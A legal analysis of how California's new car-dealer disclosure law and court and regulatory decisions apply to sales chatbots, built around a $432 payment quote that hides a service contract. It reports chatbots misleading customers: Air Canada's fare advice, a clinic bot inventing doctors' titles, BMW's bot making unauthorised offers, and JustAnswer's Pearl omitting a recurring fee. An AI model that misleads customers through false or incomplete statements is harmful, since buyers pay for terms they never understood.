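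The dealer has a better argument about timing. The Act lets dealers include the payment and add-on disclosures in the document that California already requires at the desk, which shows monthly payments with and without add-ons. A dealer could therefore quote $432 a month in the chat on Tuesday and give the $31,115 total on Saturday. But the duty to disclose the total arises "when making" a written statement about a monthly payment, which suggests that the total belongs in the same message. If courts side with the dealer, the Act will do little to help shoppers compare loans before they visit.

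The section also exempts the use of online tools that let consumers "adjust financing parameters". Lawmakers presumably had in mind payment calculators with sliders for the deposit and the loan term, but a dealer might claim that a chatbot which recalculates the payment on request is such a tool. The exception is loosely drafted. It appears in the subdivision on comparing payments, but under its wording, using these tools does not violate any part of the section, including the price duty. A court that interprets the Act liberally in favour of buyers would probably not let a chatbot avoid every disclosure merely because a shopper can ask it to change the loan term.

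The Act deals least well with the hidden service contract. A dealer must say that an add-on is optional when it makes a written statement "about an add-on product or service", and "about $432 a month" doesn't mention one. The federal rule covered statements made "expressly or by implication", but California left those words out. Read literally, the Act requires more from an assistant that mentions the service contract than from one that includes it in the payment without saying so.

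The buyer would then have to rely on the Act's ban on misrepresentations, which covers material information about what a car costs to buy or finance and any aspect of an add-on. The ban also covers the availability of a car at the quoted price, whether a shopper is preapproved, and whether the dealer will keep a cash down payment if the sale falls through. A dealer whose assistant told everyone who gave an email address that they were preapproved would very likely violate the ban. The $432 quote is true but incomplete, and the dealer would argue that only a false statement is a misrepresentation. The buyer could cite California's older cases on partial statements, and could also sue under the state's other consumer laws, which the Act leaves in place.

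### Voice agents

Fewer of these duties apply when the shopper telephones, because the first-reply duty covers only written communications and the payment and add-on duties cover only written statements. A voice agent can tell a caller that the car is available and costs "about $432 a month" without giving the total price or the total of the payments, but it may not misrepresent either.

The federal rule would have covered the call. It required dealers to give the price in their first response in any medium, and to make spoken disclosures loud and slow enough for ordinary people to understand. California limits these duties to writing, which gives dealers a reason to move price questions to the telephone. A text after the call may bring the price duty back. If a dealer who has never written to the shopper texts "See you Saturday at 11 for the Honda", that message is the first written communication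 about a specific car and must include the price. A transcript that an app displays while its voice agent speaks would probably have to include the price too.

Combined with Regulation Z, this has an odd result when a shopper asks what it would cost to finance the car. A voice agent that answers must give an APR but need not give the cash price, while a chatbot must give the cash price but need not give the APR unless its reply counts as an advertisement.

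### After the buyer signs

Buyers of used cars priced at $50,000 or less can now cancel within three days, starting the day after they sign. Previously they had to buy a two-day cancellation option in advance, and few did. The buyer must return the car in person, in the same condition apart from reasonable wear, and must not have driven it more than 400 miles. The dealer may charge a restocking fee of 1.5% of the sale price, but no less than $200 and no more than $600. The fee on the example car is about $285. The dealer may also charge $1 for each mile driven beyond 250, up to $150.

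This right partly addresses the complaint that the loan papers come too late. A buyer who reads them at home on Sunday and notices the 14.9% rate can undo the deal. But the buyer pays $285 to correct an omission that the dealer could have avoided with one line in a chat. The right also doesn't help someone who doesn't notice the service contract until the following month.

A dealer must explain the right to cancel in a separate document and on the first page of the contract, but its assistant doesn't have to mention it. However, if a shopper asks about it and the assistant answers "All sales are final", the dealer has misrepresented a required disclosure, which is itself a violation.

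The Act also bans charging for add-ons that wouldn't benefit the buyer. Its examples include oil changes for an electric car and a service contract that is void because of earlier crash damage. A dealer may still sell the $1,495 service contract if it covers the car and the buyer chooses it, even if the buyer never makes a claim. The ban is therefore narrower than a summary accompanying KQED's *As of Oct. 1, There Are New Rules for Buying a Car* (2026) suggests, which describes the Act as blocking charges for optional add-ons. California did not copy the federal requirement of express, informed consent, which would have done more to stop a dealer from adding the contract to the payment without the buyer noticing.

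Dealers must keep records for two years, including all written sales and financing messages exchanged with anyone who signs a contract, and written inquiries and responses about specific cars. The second category seems to cover chats with people who never buy. A shopper can also ask in writing for a copy of the first communication. The exemption for records that payment calculators generate applies only to the paragraph on proving that prices were properly disclosed, so it shouldn't allow a dealer to delete ordinary chat transcripts. The federal rule would also have required dealers to keep sales scripts and training materials. A regulator could have argued that a system prompt is a sales script, though a dealer would have replied that the rule covered only materials it "disseminated".

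The Act sets no damages or fines of its own. Buyers and prosecutors will presumably use existing California laws, such as the Unfair Competition Law, which already prohibits unlawful business practices. The law firm Hudson Cook doubts that the state needed another statute. It notes that Californians file far more complaints about cars than lawsuits, and suggests that most of the complaints may lack merit. A simpler explanation is that a lawsuit over a $1,495 service contract is rarely worth the trouble. If dealers comply, a disclosure in the first reply helps that buyer without a lawsuit. The Act is only two months old, so appeals courts have had little chance to decide how it applies to chat.

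### The same chat in other states

Most of these duties apply only in California. In a state with no price-disclosure law, a dealer's assistant can answer "Yes, it's still available" without giving the price. If it quotes "about $432 a month", the shopper must rely on Section 5 and the state's UDAP law. Under California's Act, omitting the price is a violation as soon as the dealer sends the message, whereas a case under those general laws first requires proof of deception.

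The FTC's Used Car Rule applies in most of the country, but it mainly covers warranties. Dealers must display a Buyers Guide on each used car for sale. The form shows whether the car comes with a warranty or is sold "as is", and what share of repair costs the dealer will pay. It doesn't include the price, the monthly payment or the APR. If the dealer sells service contracts, the form generally has a ticked box showing that one is available at extra cost. That might alert the buyer in the example, but it wouldn't show that the $432 already includes one.

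The Used Car Rule prohibits dealers from contradicting the Buyers Guide, the form on the car's window, orally or in writing. This limits what a dealer's chatbot can say. If the form says "as is" and the chatbot writes "Don't worry, the engine is covered for 90 days", the dealer has broken the rule. But the rule doesn't require the chatbot to mention warranties. Federal law relies on the form to disclose warranty terms, and a shopper using the chatbot at home won't see it.

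Section 501.976 of the Florida Statutes requires an advertised car price to include every charge the customer has to pay, apart from taxes, tags, registration and title fees. A Florida dealer therefore can't leave a compulsory document fee out of its advertised price, so Florida's rule is closer than California's to the FTC's position. But the duty applies only when a dealer advertises a price, and an assistant that confirms a car is available hasn't done so. A dealer could argue that a monthly payment sent to one shopper isn't an advertised price either. Florida's law protects the shopper better than California's on the $85 document fee, but less well on the $18,995 that the chatbot never mentioned.

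## What courts and tribunals have decided about chatbot statements

No court appears to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 on a claim that a seller's chatbot left out a term, though such a case may exist because small-claims disputes and settlements often go unreported. As of mid-June 2026, US courts had apparently not even decided a case about a false statement by a seller's chatbot, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). WBK's *Litigation Developments* describes an FTC complaint over the fees a company charged people who signed up through an AI chatbot, but a complaint is only an allegation. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) reports no South African ruling on chatbots either.

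Canadian and German decisions hold that a company is responsible for false statements by its chatbot, while a Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for the discount on 17 November.

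Air Canada refused. In the chatbot's reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal without a lawyer.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. According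 to DLA Piper, AB 316 prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

Moffatt then had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The last column applies them to the used-car quote of "about $432 a month", which included an undisclosed $1,495 service contract.

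| What the customer must prove | Moffatt's case | The $432 quote |
|---|---|---|
| The seller owed a duty of care | Yes, because the airline was selling Moffatt a service | Probably yes, for the same reason |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The advice contradicted the airline's policy | The figure is accurate, so the buyer must show that the omission made it misleading |
| The seller was careless | Air Canada took no reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Depends on whether the dealer checked what its quotes left out |
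| The customer reasonably relied on it | Yes | Harder, because the buyer later signed loan papers |
| The reliance caused a loss | C$650.88 | At most $2,270, less whatever the service contract was worth |

Air Canada's best argument against reliance was that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. A car dealer whose signed contract included the correct term would have a stronger argument, because courts expect people to read a contract they sign more than they expect them to follow a link.

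The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that govern its fares, but it only described the terms and never filed them. Rivers therefore held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. He did not decide whether a seller's written terms can override what its chatbot tells a customer, so an airline that files its terms could raise the same defence.

Rivers calculated the loss using a bereavement fare of C$380 each way, which an airline representative had quoted to Moffatt by telephone, plus taxes and charges. With interest and fees, Air Canada owed C$812.02. The figures in the decision add up to damages of C$670.88, which is C$20 more than Moffatt was awarded, apparently because of two C$10 arithmetic errors. The method of calculating damages would matter more to a car buyer. Rivers described the usual measure as the difference between the price paid and the market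 value, so a dealer could argue that a $1,495 service contract was worth about that much, leaving little or no loss to recover.

Moffatt had also spoken to an airline representative on the day of the death, and there was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether customers could claim the discount after travelling. Rivers noted this apparent omission but did not rely on it, because the chatbot had given Moffatt a wrong answer in writing. The word "misleading" in the second element could cover half-truths, but Rivers did not decide which ones.

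*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts. Rivers also did not say what technology the chatbot used. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have followed a script, so the error could have been an outdated line that someone at the airline wrote. Rivers's reasoning would cover a language model too, since he treated everything on the website alike. However, a company using a language model could argue that it took reasonable care even though nobody can predict the system's exact replies. Air Canada did not make that argument.

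### A clinic's chatbot in Germany

A German company made that argument and lost. Aesthetify sells cosmetic treatments, and its two managing doctors appear in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website said, in answer to a question, that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had the qualification, and in two further answers the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

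Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside developer had trained it only on the company's own accurate web pages. The court held that the answers were still the company's commercial conduct, because the company had deployed the chatbot and could control it. It cited the ease with which the company had fixed the problem after the complaint as evidence of that control. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. It thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company was unlikely to have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

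The court left open whether a company must answer for errors that a user provokes with leading questions. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Of the chatbot rulings, this one is closest to a case about a missing term. It involved a seller's own assistant under consumer law, and the court noted that "conduct" in German unfair-competition law includes omissions. But the company's fix shows how stopping a false statement can create an omission. Aesthetify instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppresses the word in replies. A patient who now asks whether Dr. Rick is a specialist may get a polite answer that avoids the question. The court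 did not consider whether that would mislead anyone. A dealer whose assistant misquoted an interest rate might be tempted to do the same by blocking it from mentioning rates.

### Google's AI Overviews

Sixteen days later a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the written answers that appear above its search results. Someone had searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview described subscription traps and a shop known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies, although none of the web pages it cited made that connection.

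Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google alone could influence the algorithms, and it could have checked the overview against its sources. The court was willing to consider a duty to check that arose only after a complaint, but Google had received a complaint and had not checked.

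Google also pointed out that users could check the answer by following the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the headline. A reply of "about $432 a month" also makes sense by itself, and a shopper may well stop there.

The decision gives buyers limited help, though, because the claimants were the businesses described in the overview, they sued to protect their reputations, and the order is interim. Google has said it intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) groups the Munich and Hamm decisions with earlier ones from Frankfurt and Hamburg, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system before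 the public now "owns what that system says". The German rulings point that way, but the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, and higher courts could still overturn the Munich and Hamm decisions.

### A promise that did not bind the chatbot's provider

In 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court (City News Service, *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*). Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

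The judgment is not public, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) gives a detailed account based on a post by the court. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own. It had not made one for the company either, because the company had not used it to communicate any intention to pay compensation. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a statement. His claim over the false information also failed, because the company had taken standard measures to improve accuracy, had warned users in several prominent places that answers might be wrong, and had caused him no proven loss. Neither side appealed.

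| Decision | Whose chatbot or AI system | What it got wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, February 2024 | An airline's, on its own fares | When customers could claim a discount | Damages of C$650.88 |
| Hangzhou, December 2025 | An AI company's, on a university | A campus, followed by a promise to pay | Claim dismissed |
| Hamm, May 2026 | A clinic's, on its own doctors | Their qualifications | Order to stop, appeal allowed |
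| Munich, May 2026 | A search engine's, on another business | Links to scams | Interim order to stop |

The outcomes differ partly because the claimants asked for different things. Liang wanted the court to enforce a promise, which required evidence that the company meant to make one. Moffatt only had to show that Air Canada had carelessly misled him, not that it had agreed to give late discounts. The German claimants wanted the statements to stop, and the Munich court did not require fault for that.

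The subject of the question also matters. Air Canada and Aesthetify could have checked what their chatbots said about their own fares and staff. The Hangzhou court thought it unrealistic to expect a company to verify answers on every subject a user might raise. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Munich decision, since Google's overviews also cover every subject. But Google had ignored a specific complaint, and the Munich court saw no warning in the overview's text.

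A car dealer's assistant is much more like Air Canada's chatbot than the one in Liang's case. Even the Hangzhou court's reasoning might not protect the dealer, because a dealer who loads prices into an assistant is using it to communicate the dealer's own intentions. Once a court decides that a false statement is the company's own, the rest of the case is often simple, but a buyer who complains about an omission must still show that the silence was unlawful.

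### An incomplete advertisement

The closest ruling on missing information concerns advertisements. Hanseatic, which sells household appliances, sent product data to Google, and Google decided where and how to advertise the products. Two of the advertisements gave an appliance's efficiency rating as "Energy: D" but omitted the range of possible ratings, which EU rules require. The lower courts held that Hanseatic was not responsible because Google had designed the advertisements. On 11 March 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected that reasoning and sent the case back, according to Härting's *Energy efficiency labelling on Google Ads*. It held that Hanseatic could be liable for the omission because it had outsourced its own advertising, supplied the data and paid for each click.

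"Energy: D" and "about $432 a month" are both accurate, but both omit what a shopper needs to interpret them. The ruling suggests that a German seller can't escape liability for missing information merely because someone else's system wrote the message. But the law prescribed exactly what the appliance advertisements had to show. Where the law doesn't specify what to disclose, as with a service contract that a chat never mentions, a court would have to decide whether the information was necessary.

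### BMW Toronto's offer

A car dealer's chatbot caused a dispute over price that never reached a court. Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto because it needed expensive repairs. "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text, exactly what he still owed on the car. Edelstein (2026) reports in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* that a salesperson then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealer would pay at most C$20,000. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it. Its sales manager said the chatbot had treated the loan balance as the price the dealer would pay because of an employee's miscommunication.

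It is unclear whether the parties ever had a contract. Giacomelli had not accepted the C$27,162.79 offer. According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, he asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and invited him to come in and "lock in today at 3:30". A counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so if there was a contract, it was probably for C$28,000. "Sounds reasonable" could be an acceptance, but "lock in" suggests the commitment would come at the meeting. A lawyer CBC consulted thought the appointment made it reasonable to believe the two sides had a deal.

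The $432 quote is even less likely to be a contractual offer because it includes the word "about" and omits the loan length and total price. A buyer therefore could not hold the dealer to it as a promise to sell the car alone for that payment.

**Authority.** If a business leads customers to believe that someone can make deals for it, it generally has to honour the deals that person makes. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the same should apply to customer-service chatbots, because the business chooses to use them and is best placed to prevent the harm. In Giacomelli's case, Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI, and a reader commenting on The Autopian's article quotes a screenshot in which Quinn promises to have "the team review it for a value". If that is accurate, Giacomelli had little reason to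 doubt Quinn's authority and could reasonably assume that a person had approved the figure.

Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) advises dealers not to let a chatbot make binding offers without human approval. BMW Toronto has since reserved buy-back offers for its staff. A limit like this prevents mistakes if the software enforces it. A policy that customers cannot see would do little to change what they reasonably believe about the chatbot's authority.

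BMW Toronto's better argument would probably have been that the price was a mistake. In common-law countries such as Canada, a party can usually escape a contract if the other side knew, or should have known, that the terms were a mistake. Quinn's figure matched the loan balance to the cent and was about 36% above what the dealer said it would pay. But dealers sometimes offer to pay off a customer's loan, and Giacomelli may not have known what his car was worth.

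California courts can be more lenient toward the seller. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer tried to buy it at that price. The California Supreme Court found that the two had a contract but let the dealer rescind it, because the dealer had acted in good faith and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable. A chatbot's misreading of a loan balance is a similar error.

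Contract law offers limited help to a buyer who is mistaken because a chatbot omitted a term. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), an English racehorse trainer bought oats that he believed were old, and the farmer delivered new ones. The judges held that a seller may stay silent when a buyer misjudges the goods, but not when the seller knows that the buyer misunderstands what the seller is promising. The car buyer could argue that the dealer knew "about $432 a month" sounded like a promise about the car alone. But that argument weakens once the buyer signs a contract that lists the service contract.

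BMW Toronto would have been safer if Quinn's first message had said that its figures were estimates and that only a manager could approve a purchase. Giacomelli could hardly have treated the offer as firm after that. The same disclaimer would protect the dealer who quoted $432 much less, because an estimate can also mislead. McMillan recommends that companies warn users that a chatbot may be inaccurate, but cautions that such warnings may not give full protection. The Munich court observed that if users had to check every overview themselves, the feature would lose much of the value that Google claimed for it.

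### When the written contract claims to be the whole agreement

Many sales contracts contain a clause saying that the document is the whole agreement and replaces anything the parties said earlier. The clause is most effective against a buyer who wants to enforce an earlier promise. If the chatbot had quoted $401 a month for the car and the buyer signed a contract for $432, the clause would make it very difficult for the buyer to hold the seller to the lower payment.

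A whole-agreement clause has less effect when the chatbot quoted $432 and the contract lists the same figure. The buyer is claiming that an incomplete quote led them to sign, not trying to add a promise to the contract or contradict it. That is a claim of misrepresentation or deception, which American courts often allow despite such a clause. In *Riverisland* (2013), borrowers said that a lender's officer had promised them a two-year extension, but the document they signed gave them about three months. The California Supreme Court let them present evidence of the promise to prove fraud. It did not decide how much their failure to read the document would weaken their case, and a car buyer who overlooked the line for the service contract would face the same difficulty.

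The wording of a contract clause can determine whether it blocks a lawsuit over false statements. In *Italian Cowboy Partners* (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that a standard whole-agreement clause did not stop a restaurant from suing over its landlord's false assurances about a building. The outcome can change if the buyer expressly agrees that they did not rely on particular statements. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), New York's highest court enforced such a clause against the buyer of a lease, covering statements about the building's expenses. A dealer might therefore add a line saying that the buyer has not relied on any payment quoted by the website's assistant.

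Such a line would most weaken a half-truth claim, which depends on the buyer having relied on the $432 quote. It would have nothing to disclaim in a pure omission claim, because the buyer relied on no statement, but courts are less likely to accept that kind of claim.

Consumer statutes give the buyer more protection. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, voids any waiver of its protections, so a dealer cannot remove them with a contract clause. A clause also matters little when a regulator or consumer group sues to stop a practice. Verbraucherzentrale NRW won its order against Aesthetify without having to show that any patient had signed anything.

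A recent American case suggests that a written contract may itself be part of the deception. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Whirlpool and AIG WarrantyGuard over a service plan for a KitchenAid dishwasher. *Ninth Circuit Revives Dishwasher Warranty Class Action Against Whirlpool* (Maatman, Riley and Underwood, 2026) explains that the customer had plausibly alleged that the offer letter and the service contract, read together, could deceive a reasonable consumer under Washington's consumer protection law. The court held only that the trial judge had dismissed the case too early, so the companies may still win.

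The car buyer could ask a court to read the chat and the loan papers together in the same way. If the papers list "Service contract, optional, $1,495" on its own line, the dealer can argue that no reasonable buyer would still be misled at signing. If they add the $1,495 to the cash price, as Regulation Z allows, the buyer could read every page and still not learn what the $432 includes.

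## What regulators have pursued

On 13 January 2026 the FTC sued JustAnswer, a website where people pay for answers from vets, lawyers, mechanics and other experts. The agency alleges that the site's chatbot, Pearl, invites visitors to "join" for $1 or $5, and that the company also charges them a monthly fee of $28 to $125, which it discloses mostly in small print. This seems to be the closest an American regulator has come to a case about a term that a chatbot left out. No court has ruled on the facts. Most of what is public comes from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), which gives only the agency's side but relies heavily on JustAnswer's own data and internal messages.

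### From a search advertisement to a monthly charge

As of spring 2023, 99% of JustAnswer's customers had signed up after clicking a search advertisement, which gave no price. The advertisement took them to a page with a chat box that filled the screen on a phone. Visitors must go through Pearl, the chat assistant, to use the service. Pearl asks about their problem and then sends them to a payment form. In a March 2025 screenshot of a chat about a pet, Pearl's last message included "Here's a secure form to join JustAnswer for $5 (fully-refundable)".

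On a desktop computer, the form opened beside the chat, so Pearl's offer stayed visible while the customer typed in a card number. A block of text, in smaller type than almost anything else on the page, appeared between the card fields and a large "Confirm now" button. By pressing the button, the customer agreed to pay the join fee and a $39 membership fee, which was due that day and every month until they cancelled. Someone who expected to pay $5 would have paid $44 that day.

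The monthly fee depended on the subject the customer first came to ask about. In October 2024, customers who came to consult a mechanic paid $47 and those who came to consult a lawyer paid $79, although every subscriber could ask about anything. By November 2025 the company said it charged all new customers $65.

JustAnswer had sometimes disclosed the fee more openly. From late 2022, its payment form stated both the join fee and the monthly price above the card fields. Some landing pages also mentioned the fee about halfway down, but the company's own tracking showed that fewer than half of the people who signed up scrolled at all, and fewer than a tenth reached the bottom. Around mid-2024, more than a year into the FTC's investigation, JustAnswer stopped mentioning the fee on most landing pages and, on most payment forms, moved it into the small print.

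Scrolling data like this could matter in other cases too. A dealer whose chatbot answers "$432 a month, see terms" can find out how many shoppers click the link. If few do, the dealer will struggle to argue that the link adequately disclosed the 14.9% rate.

### Complaints, card disputes and four missing words

Between February 2020 and July 2024, JustAnswer's customer-service staff tagged 679,035 complaints as "unaware of recurring membership", an average of about 12,500 a month. They used the tag for customers who did not know about the continuing charges or thought they had paid once for one answer, and a different tag for those who were only unsure what membership cost. Many people evidently misunderstood the deal, or said they had, but the share of customers who complained is unknown because the FTC does not give the number of sign-ups over the same period. Nearly two years of the count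 also fall before January 2022, the earliest date for which the agency describes the sign-up pages.

In 2022, about 238,000 people, more than 8% of active users, disputed a JustAnswer charge with their card company, and over 115,000 of them called it fraudulent. The company refunded $7.9 million to more than 90,000 customers under the heading "Payment Confusion", while its agents turned down half of such requests. It also used a card-network service that automatically refunds disputed charges before they count against the merchant. According to an internal presentation, this service kept JustAnswer out of the networks' enforcement programmes.

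Even so, 8% is not the share of customers Pearl misled. Some people dispute charges they understood, and others never notice a charge or decide that $39 isn't worth disputing.

A 2021 experiment may hurt JustAnswer more than the complaints do. The company tested two versions of Pearl's closing message, one offering membership "for only $1 plus a monthly plan" and the other omitting "plus a monthly plan". Significantly fewer people signed up when the message mentioned the monthly plan. In interviews, most people who saw the longer version understood that they would become members immediately, but this was less clear to those who saw the shorter one. According to the FTC, JustAnswer and its chief executive, Andrew Kurtzig, saw the results and chose the shorter version because it brought in more customers.

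Regulators usually show that a missing term is material by relying on a presumption that cost matters to buyers, but here the company had measured the effect itself. However, the FTC does not say how large the drop was or how many people the researchers interviewed. The phrase "a monthly plan" also doesn't reveal the price, so some people it put off might have accepted the real terms. Still, a company that removes a phrase because it deters buyers will struggle to argue that buyers didn't care about it.

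Staff had warned about the same message. In July 2022, at Kurtzig's request, employees went through the purchase as a customer would. One supervisor reported that Pearl's offer contained "nothing about a membership charge" and that the fee on the form was "small enough to be missed", because customers assumed they already knew the total cost. Her explanation could apply to many sales chats, since a shopper who has just had the deal explained has little reason to study the form that follows.

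### Who chose Pearl's words

Michigan Public (2026) describes JustAnswer's service as using a language model to generate answers and a human to handle follow-up questions and check facts. Pearl's closing line, however, looks like a script, which suggests that JustAnswer chose the omission, if the allegations are true. The line's wording barely changed between the FTC's screenshots of March and August 2025, and the company had tested versions of it on customers.

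The FTC's case against JustAnswer is simpler than one against a dealer whose assistant had learned from past sales to avoid mentioning interest rates. That dealer would have no rejected draft in its files. The FTC could still allege deception, which does not require intent, but it would lack the kind of evidence that makes this case vivid.

The FTC says that nobody could join for $5, so it treats Pearl's offer as false or misleading, not merely incomplete. The dealer's $432 car quote, by contrast, is accurate, so a regulator would first have to show that shoppers took it as the payment for the car alone.

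FTC officials announced the lawsuit after a 2–0 vote. They presented it as an effort to make online sellers "transparently price their services", not as an AI case, and the press release doesn't mention the chatbot.

### The online-subscription statute

Two of the three counts against JustAnswer rest on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. It covers online sales with a "negative option", meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as agreement to be charged. A subscription that renews until the customer cancels is the standard example. The seller must do three things:

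- clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging
- provide a simple way to stop the recurring charges

The FTC accuses JustAnswer of failing to disclose the terms properly and of charging people without informed consent. The remaining count alleges that the $1 or $5 offer was deceptive under Section 5. The FTC does not accuse the company of making cancellation too hard.

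ROSCA makes a pure omission unlawful, which Section 5 generally does not. A seller that says nothing misleading about renewal still breaks the law if it fails to disclose it. But the duty falls on the seller, which can make the disclosure anywhere the customer will notice it before giving a card number. Pearl could lawfully say nothing about the monthly fee if the payment page disclosed it well enough and Pearl's own offer was not deceptive.

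Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the FTC has had much more difficulty winning refunds in court for a violation of Section 5 alone. A ROSCA violation, however, counts as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds and civil penalties. To win penalties, it must show that the company knew it was breaking the law or that the circumstances imply it did. The supervisor's report and the 2021 test would help show this, as would the FTC's allegation that JustAnswer had in-house and outside lawyers with ROSCA expertise.

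ROSCA would not help the buyer in the used-car example, who agrees to 72 fixed payments with no renewal. It probably would apply if the dealer's chatbot sold a roadside-assistance plan online with a free first month, then a charge of $15 a month until the buyer cancelled.

### JustAnswer's defence

JustAnswer says it has "met or exceeded all legal disclosure requirements", according to PPC Land's *JustAnswer trapped consumers in hidden subscriptions* (2026). In its motion to dismiss the FTC's lawsuit, the company argued that its payment pages put the monthly fee, the renewal and the timing of charges next to the "Confirm now" button, and that customers consented by completing the purchase. It also accused the agency of stretching ROSCA to impose formatting requirements that Congress never wrote (MLex's *JustAnswer moves to dismiss US FTC's ROSCA complaint over misleading subscription signups*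 (2026)).

This argument has some merit, because every customer had to press that button, and on the March 2025 form the fee was in bold. The sentence gave the amount and made clear that the first payment was due that day. The FTC anticipates this argument and says that few people would notice the text, and that those who did would be confused because it contradicted Pearl's offer.

Customers kept complaining in high numbers even when the monthly price appeared above the card fields. The FTC concludes from this that the more open version wasn't clear enough either. JustAnswer could respond that some people will miss any disclosure, and that the law only requires it to be noticeable.

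JustAnswer and Kurtzig filed separate motions to dismiss on 16 March 2026, and the parties finished their written arguments on 11 May. The court had not ruled by 30 June, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026), and it appears not to have ruled by early December. A ruling for the FTC at this stage would mean only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

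### How judges read small print

A judge in the same federal court has already considered similar arguments from Uber, though the judge in the JustAnswer case doesn't have to follow that decision. The FTC and 22 states allege that Uber misled people about Uber One, a subscription that typically costs $9.99 a month. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026), issued on 10 April, the judge assumed the allegations were true and let most of the challenged federal claims go ahead. According to *FTC mostly succeeds in avoiding dismissal of claims against Uber* (2026), the states have to redraft their claims.

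Uber argued that ROSCA did not apply because customers joined by clicking a button, not by staying silent. The judge rejected this argument because the relevant silence is the customer's silence at renewal. He also noted that Uber omitted the words "or to cancel the agreement" when it quoted the definition, and he said the omission damaged its credibility.

The judge also considered three of Uber's advertising claims, with different results.

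| What Uber told customers | What it left out or put elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They could cancel without additional fees | Small print at checkout told them to cancel at least 48 hours before renewal to avoid a charge | Claim goes ahead |
| Members save an average of $25 a month | The sign-up screen did not mention that this ignored the price of membership | Claim goes ahead |
| "$0 Delivery Fee" on eligible orders | Which orders were eligible | Dismissed |

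The delivery claim failed because any reasonable reader would understand from "eligible" that some orders don't qualify. The savings claim is closer to the car quote. The plaintiffs did not deny that $25 was the true average, but the judge thought reasonable people might assume that Uber had already subtracted the membership fee. On another screen, shown only to departing members, Uber said in legible type that the estimate didn't include the fee. That disclosure protected Uber there, but not on the sign-up screen.

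By the same reasoning, a dealer's chatbot that quotes "about $432 a month" gives a true figure but leaves shoppers to guess what it covers. Uber's customers could tell from the word "eligible" that there were exceptions, but shoppers can tell from "about" only that the number is approximate, not that the payment includes a $1,495 service contract. Adding "including an optional service contract" to the reply would disclose it.

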